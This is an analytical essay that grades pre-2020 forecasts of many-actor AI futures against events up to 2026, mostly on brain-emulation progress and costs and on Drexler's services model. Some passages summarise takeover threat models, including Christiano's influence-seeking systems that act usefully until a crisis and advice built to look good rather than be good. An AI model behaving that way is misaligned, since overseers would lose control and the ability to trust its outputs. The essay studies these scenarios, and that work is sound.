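# How Many-Actor AI Scenarios Written Before 2020 Compare with What Happened from 2020 to 2026

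## What did the many-actor scenarios written before 2020 say?

A multipolar scenario is a future with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in which no single agent or project gains control of the world. Its opposite is a singleton, a single decision-making power at the highest level. A singleton could be a world government, a company whose AI no rival can match, or an AI system that no one controls. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to bring both terms into discussions of AI. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses multipolar outcomes only briefly, mostly in chapter 11.

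Three more authors wrote about many-actor futures before 2020. The economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) described an economy run by copies of human minds. The engineer Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described advanced AI as a growing range of services that many groups develop. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that AI would transform the world gradually. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he explained how gradual change with many participants could still end in disaster.

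These authors had seen almost nothing like today's AI systems. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019, a month after Drexler's report came out. The years from 2020 to 2026 are therefore a fairly clean test of their published expectations.

### Terms

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text and then adapt it to many tasks. The model computes which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a passage, and it repeats that step many times to produce a reply, a translation or a computer program.

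Training sets the network's adjustable numbers. The developer repeatedly runs text through the network, measures the error in its predictions, and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce it. Later rounds use human ratings or tasks that software can check, so that the model becomes useful as well as fluent.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. They buy or rent it, mostly as specialised chips in data centres. The amount they can get limits how large a model they can train and how many customers they can serve.

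A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. They are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can copy, run and alter the model. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the weights.

With an API, or application programming interface, the developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers, and customers' software sends requests and gets answers back, usually for a fee. The developer can change the price or cut a customer off. It can't do either to someone who has already downloaded an open-weight model, so the choice between an API and open weights affects who controls a capability once it exists.

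An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little human input between steps. The frontier is the level of the most capable models at a given time. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the developer that first has it to others.

### Four accounts of a world with many AI systems

The actors in Hanson's scenario are brain emulations, or ems, which are computer models of particular scanned brains, detailed enough to behave as those brains would. Hanson counted three great disruptions in history (the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry). In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE), he called ems "a good guess" for the source of another, sometime in the next century. In his book, he explores what would follow if ems were the first cheap human-level AI. The em population grows very fast.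 Most ems are copies of the best few hundred humans, typically run at a thousand times human speed, and crowd into a few dense cities. Many are "spurs", copies that last a few hours before they end or retire. All humans have to stop working, though as a group they are rich. The era may last only a year or two.

In that summary, competition stops one group from seizing the em economy, rather than any rule or institution. Hanson expected em wages to fall until they barely cover the cost of an em's existence. Wages fall that far only where many sellers offer nearly the same labour, since a sole owner of all ems could keep the price up. The presence of many actors is therefore closer to an assumption of his economics than a conclusion from it. Hanson had defended that assumption in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, arguing that progress comes from many small innovations that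 spread through an economy.

The scenario in Bostrom's chapter depends on several conditions, which *Superintelligence 17*, a summary for an online reading group on the book, lists as cheap substitutes for human workers, rapid introduction, little regulation and strong protection of property. The actors are humans who own capital, humans who own none, and digital minds, which may be emulations or another kind of AI. The chapter is mostly about economics. Wages settle near the price of the substitute, and capital, which now includes the AI, earns all the income. If new minds receive resources from a common pool, their numbers grow until resources run short, because the kinds that copy themselves most come to dominate. Bostrom thought this could be avoided by requiring parents to provide for their offspring from their own resources. The chapter has little on takeover because it assumes that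 nobody has taken over. Bostrom thought such a world might arise by itself or because people arranged it for safety. He added that it is harder to analyse than a singleton because the analyst also has to know how the agents interact.

Drexler wrote his report as a series of shared documents between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in reply to discussions among AI safety researchers. His actors are independent research groups, mostly in companies and universities, and the clients they serve. The technology is a set of services that each focus on a particular task; his standard example is language translation. He called the fully developed version comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a model in which general intelligence is a property of many services together, including services that develop new ones. Automated research drives the growth. Drexler argued that advances in AI will eventually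 speed up every human task, including the parts of AI research that people still do, and so will speed up AI research without any system having to rewrite itself.

Drexler argued that the wider research ecosystem would prevent any one AI system from taking over, because its total capability would exceed that system's own. People could also train and run the same AI architecture any number of times for different purposes, so a dangerous system would exist alongside peers that its opponents could use to contain it. He thought a prepared world could also install AI-run security services in advance, after extensive simulated contests between attackers and defenders. But he thought the methods of the time suggested that only groups with access to large-scale computing could compete. He also thought that if progress accelerated steeply while each group relied on its own proprietary tools, wide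 gaps could open between competitors and leave the strongest capabilities with one leader.

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* describes many people and firms trying to build powerful AI using machine learning in any form. It argues from the general engineering principle that a slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so when many people are trying, somebody builds the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would bring almost as much economic growth and military strength. Weaker systems would therefore change the world before the best one arrived, and no project would come to dominate a world whose economy was still ordinary.

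Christiano gave this view a measurable form. Daniel Kokotajlo, in a note for the research group AI Impacts, quotes his definition, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. That means growth of about 19 per cent a year comes before growth of 100 per cent. Kokotajlo compared the rule with estimates of past output and found only two apparent exceptions, both before 3,000 BC. Bostrom reserved the word "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries, while Christiano's slow takeoff could end within a few years. A slow takeoff also need not be multipolar. Christiano contrasted a breakthrough in a small group with continuous acceleration, but he allowed that the acceleration might happen inside a large firm.

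*What failure looks like* describes a gradually changing world in which corporations, investors, police forces, legislatures and states all use AI. The first half of the essay is about measurement. Machine learning is good at goals that people can measure over short periods, such as reducing reported crime or raising profit, and much worse at achieving the things those numbers stand for. As each institution optimises its numbers, they drift away from what people wanted, and repairing them becomes too complicated for human reasoning. The second half is about AI systems that seek influence. Training would not weed them out, because it keeps whatever performs well, and performing well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not claim to know how often such systems would appear. If they spread, he expected them to behave usefully until some crisis, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack,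 set off a cascade of failures from which humans could not recover.

In this story, only broad deployment rules out a single winner, and it does little to protect humans, because they can lose control to many systems as completely as to one.

### The rival picture

The many-actor scenarios responded to a view in which one project outruns all the others. It builds an AI that is good at AI research, the AI improves itself, and each improvement makes the next one quicker. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in the 1960s and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Drexler traced later risk models to a specific version of the idea, in which most of the world's ability to develop AI sits inside a single self-transforming agent. Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes to days, too short for rivals to copy the work or for governments to react. The world may look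 ordinary just before takeoff because the earlier, weaker systems were not very useful. After takeoff, the leading system or whoever controls it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take over the world. Drexler doubted that anyone could take over without provoking powerful opponents to strike first. Christiano, though known as a gradualist, put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

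### Where the authors part ways

The scenarios disagree first about technology. Hanson built on emulation, while Drexler and Christiano extrapolated from machine learning. Bostrom's multipolar chapter has much in common with Hanson's economy, but Bostrom did not share Hanson's premise. The chapter's argument needs only cheap substitutes for human workers, whether emulation or AI comes first. *Superintelligence 17* lists the order of arrival among the questions for further research. Earlier in his book, in the chapter on paths to superintelligence, Bostrom thought it fairly likely that AI would arrive first even if emulation research moved quickly, since partial knowledge of the brain could help engineers build brain-inspired AI before anyone finished a complete emulation.

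The scenarios also differ on whether fast progress leaves room for many actors. Hanson's future is extremely fast and still has many actors. He said in the MIT IDE interview that the em revolution, once it appeared, could happen within five years. For Christiano, speed would end the many-actor world. He wrote in *What failure looks like* that broad deployment becomes less and less likely as progress gets faster, and that with a fast enough takeoff the same problems would unfold inside one AI lab. Drexler expected automated research to be fast and thought that many groups could share in it, unless proprietary tools let one of them get far ahead. Evidence of rapid progress therefore weakens Christiano's route to a world of many actors but not Hanson's. Its effect on Drexler's depends mainly on who owns the research tools.

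Drexler and Christiano also disagree about whether people stay in charge. Drexler thought leaders would hand over tactical decisions, where speed often matters most, but keep strategic ones, where quality matters more. He reasoned that an AI able to make an excellent decision could equally well give a person excellent options to choose from. In Christiano's scenario, advisers, both human and automated, have learned to produce advice that looks good, and those in charge can no longer tell whether it is good. He thought some states might slow down, but expected them to fall behind economically and militarily. The main disagreement is over whether people can still judge the options AI systems offer once those systems reason better than they do.

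A smaller dispute was over whether small failures would serve as warnings before large ones. Drexler argued that large failures rarely come before small ones, just as small aircraft crashed before large ones, so developers would have long experience of things going wrong by the time the stakes were high. Christiano thought that success in dealing with small failures might also prevent medium-sized ones, removing the shock that would prompt a serious response.

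### The expectations and the grades

The table restates the accounts as claims about the world, with a judgement of how firmly each author stood behind them.

| Expectation | Author | Strength of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation provides the first cheap human-level AI | Hanson | Moderate: "a good guess", but the premise of the whole book |
| General ability comes from many task-focused systems together | Drexler | Strong, and partly a recommendation |
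| AI arrives as services, and autonomous agents remain optional | Drexler | Strong, though he expected people to want some systems that plan and act |
| Many groups have the capacity for advanced AI research | Drexler; Christiano by implication | Moderate: Drexler expected it but left strong centralisation open |
| Weaker versions of powerful AI come first and already transform the world | Christiano | Strong: the central argument of the essay |
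| Competing in AI requires access to large-scale computing | Drexler | Moderate: an inference from the methods of the time, with no forecast of who would control the computing |
| AI speeds up AI research in increments, without a self-rewriting agent | Drexler | Very strong on the mechanism, open on who gains |
| Wages fall to about the cost of the machine substitute | Hanson, Bostrom | Strong but conditional, on ems for Hanson and on any cheap substitute for Bostrom |
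| World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Christiano | About two in three |
| Competition rewards what is easy to measure and punishes restraint | Christiano, in *What failure looks like* | Moderate: his idea of a realistic failure, with no probability attached |
| Leaders keep strategic decisions in human hands | Drexler | Fairly strong: "likely" |
| Small failures come before large ones and teach developers | Drexler | Strong |

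Drexler's rows need the most careful reading because he said that the services model both describes how AI development works and prescribes how it should work. If developers ignored one of his recommendations, that would not count as a failed forecast. Readers have also disagreed about what he forecast, so the wording of his report deserves more weight than the impression it left. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls a picture in which developers train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy, but concedes that Drexler may not have intended it.

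Each expectation gets one of four grades. It *held* if events between 2020 and late 2026 match it under the conditions the author set. It *held in part* if the outcome appeared only in some places or came about for a different reason than the author gave. It *failed* if those conditions were met but events contradicted it. It is *not yet tested* if the conditions have not arisen or the claim concerns a stage AI has not reached.

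Many of the claims have the form "if A, then B", and these are the easiest to grade wrongly. Hanson, for example, assumes that ems arrive before any other kind of AI reaches human-level work (A), and infers that an em economy would drive wages down to the bare cost of existence (B). If another kind of AI reaches that level first, his premise is false, but his inference from A to B is untested, because there was no em economy in which to observe wages.

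If a scenario infers B from A, and B happens for another reason, the inference is still untested and earns no credit. Hanson expected ems to displace people because ems are so similar to humans that an em better at some jobs would probably be better at nearly all of them. Where machines are very different from humans, he thought it more plausible that each side would keep many jobs. The same event can therefore bear differently on two authors who share a row in the table. A fall in wages caused by machines quite unlike people would not confirm Hanson's reasoning, but it could well support Bostrom's, which requires only a cheap substitute of any kind.

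Probabilities and dates also need careful reading. Christiano gave a fast takeoff one chance in three, so a fast takeoff would not by itself prove him wrong. Whether weaker systems arrived first, and whether they changed much, is better evidence. Hanson allowed a century for brain emulation, so his claim about timing could remain open for decades after we know which technology came first.

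## Did brain emulation come before other AI?

Brain emulation did not come first. Language models are in everyday use around the world, but nobody has yet produced a complete emulation of any animal's brain, not even that of a worm with about 300 neurons. This is limited evidence about Hanson's book, because he wrote it as a conditional forecast and attached rough odds to it. He later argued that emulations could take over much of the economy even if they arrived late.

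### What emulation requires

Hanson explained emulation by comparing the brain to an old computer program. Someone who wants to use the program on a new computer can watch what it does, guess how it works and write a new program that behaves the same way. Or they can write an emulator, which imitates the old computer on the new one, and run the program unchanged. He pointed out in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality* that the second method works even if nobody understands the program.

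To emulate a brain, engineers would need a scan that shows the type of each cell and which other cells it connects to. They would also need a model of how each type of cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out, and many cheap, fast computers working in parallel. In a talk about his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson said that none of these technologies was good enough yet, but that all of them plausibly could be within about a century.

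He thought AI that people write themselves might take longer. In 2012 he had extrapolated from AI researchers' estimates of progress in their own fields and found that human-level AI would take at least a century, possibly many centuries.

Hanson also thought that brains contain software that programmers would struggle to match. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, a blog essay, he argued that evolution had searched for useful code for eons, whereas programmers had started from almost nothing a few decades earlier. Brains have little spare room, so evolution could not keep adding code and had to organise its existing code better. Programmers have plenty of memory and tend to write new code, keep it fairly separate from the rest, and start again when it becomes too hard to change. Hanson concluded that brain code is tangled and hard to take apart but extremely general, which he thought was why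 human brains still earned the vast majority of wages. An emulation would have all of that generality without anyone having to work out where it came from.

### Hanson's timeline in September 2019

Hanson explained his reasoning about dates in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview recorded on 5 September, seven months after OpenAI published its GPT-2 paper. He estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several.

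Hanson knew that many AI researchers gave shorter estimates, typically 40 or 50 years. He distrusted those answers because they changed with the question. In one survey, respondents expected it to take about twice as long for most people to lose their jobs as for computers to be able to do almost everything. The two dates should be close together, since employers would use the computers if they were cheaper. Hanson attributed the gap to people's overconfidence about abstract, distant things. He preferred to ask researchers how far their own specialty had come in the past 20 years, because they would remember the problems they had failed to solve.

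He saw nothing exceptional in the AI boom of the time either. He counted earlier booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s, and in each one people pointed to demonstrations of things machines had not done before. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a jump, but thought computing had produced comparable jumps over the previous 70 years.

Hanson thought that innovation comes mostly in small steps, which would make an early surprise less likely. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on one discovery that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving next year is about half a per cent, which Hanson considered high enough to act on. If it depends on many separate advances, it will arrive perhaps 10 per cent earlier or later than expected, and the chance of it arriving next year is close to zero.

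Only seven years have passed, so it is too early to judge the date, but the method now looks weaker. Hanson said that past progress is a good guide only while researchers face similar problems with similar tools, and that condition did not last, because developers turned to training very large networks on text. He also mentioned an analysis in which AlphaGo was ahead of the trend over time but on trend for the computing power it used. If progress follows computing power, it speeds up whenever developers buy computing power faster, and researchers will not detect that by recalling the last 20 years.

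He said he would change his mind if a single innovation greatly improved a system's performance. An architecture that improved results by 10 per cent would not matter much to his timeline, but one that improved them by a factor of 10 or 100 would. He also suggested watching American data on how automated each of about 800 kinds of job is. The factors that predicted automation had hardly changed in 20 years, so a change in them would be informative.

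### Which brains scientists have mapped

The best account of the field's progress is *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The report uses "emulation" only for a model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing the internal causes of that behaviour, at some chosen level of biological detail. It calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation.

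The capabilities they track are close to Hanson's list, plus recording neurons at work in a living animal. A wiring map, or connectome, shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each one responds or how fast it recovers after firing, so researchers also need recordings to set those values.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Recording of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Complete, for about ten animals | About half the nervous system |
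| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brains imaged, tracing not finished | About 80 per cent of the brain, too slowly to catch every signal |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete for a female brain and for a male brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | Up to about a million neurons |
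| Human | about 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Very small areas, in patients |

The human sample is about a millionth of a brain. The mapped cube of mouse brain is about 0.2 per cent of the whole, and American researchers hope to scan about 3 per cent of a mouse brain by 2028.

Computing power is the smallest obstacle to brain emulation. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), estimates that a mouse brain made of the simplest model neurons would need about 20 GPUs, the chips that AI developers also use, and a human brain about 20,000. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University used 14,000 GPUs to simulate 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. The simulation ran 120 times slower than real time, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. Because the researchers had no human connectome, they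 estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells. They also gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of its real number of connections, so the model was not a copy of anyone's brain.

A lack of data has also held back emulation of the worm, despite its tiny nervous system. A chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as the worm has, and scientists published the worm's first connectome in 1986. Forty years later there is still no convincing emulation, because nobody has the data to set the model's values. The worm twists and swings its head as it crawls, which makes its neurons hard to record, and the best recordings of freely moving worms capture less than a third of them.

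The most useful data would combine a recording of neural activity and a wiring map from the same animal, but very few such datasets exist. Scientists at Harvard, Google Research and the Janelia research campus recorded about 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva and then imaged its brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and Schons expected the larva's full wiring map in 2026.

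Mammals will be much harder. The largest optical recordings follow a million cells about 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Schons estimates that recording a whole mouse brain would take 14 billion readings a second, 700 times as many, and a human brain about 17 trillion. Because living tissue blocks light and electrodes damage it, Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect anyone to record whole mammal brains in the foreseeable future. They would rather use small animals to learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, then apply those rules to larger brains, though nobody has yet shown that this works.

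A 2024 fly model is a good measure of the state of the art. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, used the complete wiring of a fly's brain and fed simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons. The resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well and set off a feeding response. The researchers had to silence most of the virtual brain to get this result, and the model does not reproduce flight, learning or courtship. Schons found no existing model of any animal with all the components he considers necessary. He thought a good emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons could arrive in three to eight years.

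### From the cost of a neuron to the cost of a brain

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. Rodent neurons are larger and branch more, so people need much longer to check the software's tracing. Schons estimates that this checking alone costs about $1,000 per neuron.

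| Cost per neuron | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $10 | $700 million | $860 billion |
| $0.01 | $700,000 | $860 million |

To map a mouse brain for a billion dollars, the cost per neuron would therefore have to fall from $1,000 to about $10, a factor of 100. For a human brain, it would have to fall to about one cent, a factor of 100,000.

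The starting figure may be too high. Schons also cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that put the cost of human checking for a whole mouse brain at $7 billion to $21 billion. That works out to $100 to $300 per neuron.

The cost per neuron fell from $16,500 to $100 in a little under 40 years, halving about every five years. At that rate, a fall from $1,000 to $10 would take about 35 years, and a fall to one cent would take about 85. This estimate is crude because it compares worm neurons with fish neurons, but the 85-year figure for humans is close to Hanson's guess of about a century.

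Recent progress has been faster than the trend. PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing tool from Google Research, cuts human checking by a factor of about 80, according to Schons. That alone would reduce the $1,000 cost to $12.50. Other researchers now swell brain tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can see its connections, or give each neuron its own colour code so that software can follow it more easily. Schons thinks these methods together could reduce the cost of a first mouse connectome to between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars. He estimates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, which is still more than a dollar per neuron.

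These prices cover only wiring maps, and an emulation needs much more. Schons optimistically estimates that a first convincing mouse emulation could come in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the human date could easily slip by 20 to 50 years, possibly to the late 2090s. Hanson's timeline of a century for emulation looks reasonable on these numbers, so if he made a mistake, it was about how soon other kinds of AI would arrive.

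Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would be generic brains without any particular person's memories. This is another problem for the em economy, because Hanson's ems are copies of particular people, and employers want them because the originals were already very good at their jobs. A generic brain would have to learn a trade first, so the model would also have to reproduce how a brain changes as it learns. Current models mostly leave that out.

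### Training on text made copying unnecessary

In Hanson's comparison with old software, a programmer could either understand a program well enough to rewrite it or copy it without understanding it. Training a language model takes something from each method. Developers look only at what human brains have produced, as a programmer does when rewriting an old program, but as with copying, they don't have to work out how the brain produced it. Hanson mentioned this kind of method in passing in *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, which says that statistical analysis of large datasets had generated "a few parts" of artificial code. He did not expect it to become the main route to general ability.

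Training a model to predict the next word also avoids the data shortage that holds back emulation, which needs brain data that laboratories must collect one animal at a time. People had already put an enormous amount of writing online, and each prediction can be checked against the word that actually comes next.

Text contains far less information than the brain that wrote it, though. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent something plausible. A true emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A language model is therefore a poor substitute for an em if the aim is to preserve a person, but an employer who only wants work done may not care about the missing memories.

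Language models are now tools for emulation research. On their report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that they used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to search the literature, extract data from papers and draft parts of the text, which they then checked. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole effort nearly as much as it has sped up neuron tracing, because chemistry and living tissue limit the speed of many other steps. His reasons for working on emulation have also changed. He started out hoping that brain-based models would make advanced AI safer, but he is less sure of that now because AI is moving so quickly.

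Strictly speaking, the expectation that emulation would provide the first cheap human-level AI has not yet been tested. Hanson's em era begins when ems are cheap enough to replace people in almost all jobs, and no machine can do that yet. Even on Schons's optimistic schedule, other AI would have to stall short of that level for at least two decades for emulation to get there first. But Hanson's main reason for expecting emulation to come first has already failed, because developers have built broadly capable software without understanding or copying the brain.

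### How to score a conditional book

Hanson expected the analysis in his book to be useful in at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions held, and in at least 5 per cent overall. He repeated these estimates in a later blog post called "Why Age of Em Will Happen".

Together the two numbers imply a probability, *p*, for the assumptions. If both numbers are exact and the book is useless whenever the assumptions fail, then 0.30 × *p* = 0.05, so *p* is one in six. If the book were also useful in 2 per cent of the futures where the assumptions fail, *p* would fall to about one in nine. Hanson gave both numbers as minimums, so one in six is only a rough guide to what he believed. If he thought the overall figure was 10 per cent, for example, *p* would be one in three.

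Even so, the book should be judged with Hanson's 2016 odds in mind. At one in six, emulation can still be a good guess, because it can be the most likely single possibility when the rest of the probability is spread over many others. But those odds also mean that Hanson thought his assumptions would probably fail, so they will look sensible if other AI reaches human level first.

If ems never come first, the 30 per cent claim stays untested. Delay alone does not count against Hanson either, because he said in *The Age of EM* (2017), a comment on the website Daily Speculations, that his book's forecasts do not depend much on when the transition happens.

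### The later claim of 80 per cent

In "Why Age of Em Will Happen", Hanson put the unconditional chance that his book would be a useful guide at 80 per cent, and offered to take bets at even odds. *Our Future*, a collection of Hanson's posts on Arjun Panickssery's website, dates the post to 9 July 2019, two months before the AI Impacts interview.

He was now risking a much worse Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. The score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. If the book proves not to be a useful guide, a forecast of 5 per cent scores 0.0025 and one of 80 per cent scores 0.64. If it proves useful, they score about 0.90 and 0.04.

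Raising the probability of the old assumptions could not have produced this change by itself. If the book were useful 30 per cent of the time when those assumptions held and never otherwise, the overall figure could not exceed 30 per cent, even if the assumptions were certain. Hanson had changed his claim and now argued that the book would be a good guide whenever ems arrived, even if other software had already taken over a large share of human work.

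His argument starts with the observation that old technologies often survive alongside new ones. People with cars and trains still walk, because no form of transport is best for every trip. Mental work is even more varied than travel, so one kind of software is unlikely to be best at all of it. But human brains run on biological hardware that barely improves, while computers get better every year. Software could therefore push people out of almost every job, even those better suited to human thinking.

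Emulation would remove the handicap, because ems and other software would run on the same computers and employers would choose whichever did a given job better for the money. Hanson expected them to choose ordinary software for narrow, self-contained tasks that change quickly, and ems for broad, stable tasks that depend on many other tasks, such as the higher levels of management. Since ems would soon be much cheaper than humans, they would take back many jobs that humans had lost to software. He thought the scenario would still be relevant even if ems earned only 10 per cent of world income.

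Hanson's exact claim is hard to score. He said that, within some number of economic doublings after ems become as cheap as the median human worker, there will be a period when ems earn more than some share of world income, and that the book will be a useful guide to that period. He gave no values for the number of doublings (*D*) or the share (*X*). The doublings are also counted only from when cheap ems exist, so the claim, read literally, cannot fail if they never arrive. But he called the 80 per cent unconditional, so a future without ems should count as a miss.

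### What would count against it

Hanson's forecast would look weaker if ordinary software did well at the broad, tangled work that he expected brains to keep doing, such as running a large organisation over many years. Success in narrow tasks would not count against it, because he predicted that. If software can do the broad work cheaply before brain emulations arrive, the emulations will have little work to take over. By Schons's estimates, they are between two and seven decades away.

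The way developers now build AI also weakens the argument. Hanson compared brains with code that people write in separate pieces. Developers produce a large neural network through a long automated search, and its abilities are spread across billions of numbers rather than divided into modules. It has some of the features that he thought gave brains their advantage. If such networks turn out to be as general as brains, the contrast his forecast depends on largely disappears.

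Running costs may be the most serious difficulty. Schons estimates that emulating one human brain with very simple neurons would take 20,000 GPUs, and he expects it would still run slowly because the chips would spend most of their time moving data. If a GPU cost a dollar an hour to rent, that em would cost $20,000 an hour. Cheaper chips would reduce this cost, but they would help rival software just as much. Schons also estimates that a human emulation would have roughly a thousand times as many adjustable values as the largest AI models of late 2025. An em that large would have to be far better at a job than rival software to be chosen for it.

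Nobody knows how much of that biological detail an em would need. If much simpler models of neurons were enough, ems could cost far less than estimated, and Hanson's forecast would look better. The answer will probably come from studying flies and zebrafish, where researchers can compare a model with a complete wiring map and with recordings from the living animal.

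## Did general ability come from many specialised systems?

Hanson and Drexler both expected broadly capable AI to come from combining many narrower tools. Developers instead built it by training single networks on general text. They found that the same network could translate, summarise and write programs, and specialised it for particular jobs afterwards. However, some of Hanson's reasons have proved more accurate than his conclusion.

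### Hanson's argument from lumpiness

Hanson calls innovation "lumpy" when a few big discoveries account for most of the progress in a field, and he thinks it rarely is. In his interview with AI Impacts, he offered citations as one of the most concrete measures. The most-cited papers collect a fairly small share of a field's citations, whereas they would collect most of them if a few ideas accounted for most of the progress. Hanson said the pattern is the same in every academic field, even mathematics, which people tend to picture as a few powerful results. Engineering looked similar to him. Locomotives have improved since about 1800, and the biggest jumps account for only a small part of the improvement.

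Citation counts may miss some of the lumpiness. A paper that makes a thousand later papers possible gets as many citations from them as a paper they all mention only in passing. Hanson allowed that fields might differ in some deeper way that citations don't measure.

He applied the same reasoning to tools. He said that most of the value in what people learn at school, or in what companies know how to do, lies in many specific tools, and relatively little in the most general ones. He expected the same of minds. He suspected that people who disagreed were thinking of someone like the mathematician John von Neumann, and assuming that such a person must be better at five basic things rather than at 100,000 small ones.

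Hanson accepted the standard account of why humans can do far more than chimpanzees. In this account, the two brains have much the same architecture, but modest improvements in watching, imitating and speaking took humans past a threshold, after which they could build up knowledge over generations. This supports his view that no single component makes humans smart, but it also shows that a small change can bring very broad ability if it gives a learner access to what everyone else knows. Something similar may have happened when language models became good enough to learn from ordinary writing.

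### Cyc and knowledge entered by hand

Hanson's view of intelligence led him to admire Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to give a computer common sense. People enter facts one at a time in a logical language. To record that Bob is an engineer, for example, they link an entry for Bob to one for engineers. A program called an inference engine then draws conclusions from long chains of such facts. Cyc's developer claims 25 million basic statements and 40,000 kinds of relation, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review of the two men's old debate.

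An earlier program had convinced Lenat that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. He concluded that people should enter knowledge by hand, as they did for his system Cyc, until a system knows enough to read and ask questions for itself. Hanson found this reasonable. He thought other designs might work better than Cyc, but he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed.

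Yudkowsky thought Cyc had almost no chance. He proposed replacing every English word in a system with a random string of letters and seeing what the system could still do. He said the chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but it would turn out to know nothing about the real world.

Hanson also predicted that AI systems able to use Cyc should be feasible "well before" ones able to use random human writings. Zack M. Davis quoted this line in a comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), by Jotto999, and said that language models had clearly falsified it. Davis was right, because language models learn from random human writings and their developers never needed Cyc. Hanson had partly backed down by 2011, when he allowed that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong format.

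### Drexler's map of tasks

Drexler expected machines to gain from specialisation for the same reason organisations do. A large company employs chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers. These groups can train separately and at the same time because most of what each needs to know is of little use to the others.

He pictured all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. In this picture, each AI service is a tile that covers the tasks it can do. A broad service covers a large area, and a gap between tiles means nobody has built a service for those tasks yet. On this view, general intelligence is the ability to cover the whole space, including the ability to make new tiles when someone needs them.

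This picture also suggested a way to build the system. Neural networks already represent images, sentences and products as embeddings, which are long lists of numbers, with similar things getting similar lists. If developers gave every task and every service an embedding, software could send each task to the service with the closest match. Drexler noted that the search would be fast enough because an existing algorithm could find the 100 nearest matches among more than ten million embeddings in milliseconds. A task with no close match would go to a slower service that trains new systems. If that failed too, the task would go to automated AI research.

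No outcome could have counted against Drexler's map alone, because its tiles can be any size and a single tile could cover nearly everything. But he also wrote that it would be surprising if any single network architecture were the best for choosing Go moves, recognising faces and translating English into French. He also found it hard to imagine what "single-system generalization" could even mean across the whole range of human knowledge.

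Some of Drexler's first readers expected the opposite. Hanson quoted several of them in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), a blog post about Drexler's report. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought deep learning had clearly shown that a network that learns a whole task from start to finish does better than a system that people assemble from parts. He expected specialised services to come first, because they need less computing power, and a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks later. Another critic argued that if many services needed similar abilities, merging them would probably be more efficient.

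Hanson thought these critics were repeating a mistake made by Marx and Engels, who had expected capitalism to produce a few gigantic firms. Firms usually stay smaller because they buy what they need unless they have a good reason to make it themselves. He expected the same of AI services, and thought larger systems would need more internal structure than the best systems of the time had.

The comparison with firms is useful, but once training on text works, it favours one general system over many specialised ones. A company that wants to add a chemistry department has to hire chemists, and already employing accountants doesn't make them any cheaper. A developer who trains a network on a large body of text gets some chemistry and some accounting from the same training run. Merging the services therefore saves a lot of money, which is the kind of reason Hanson gave for why firms are large.

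### One network for many tasks

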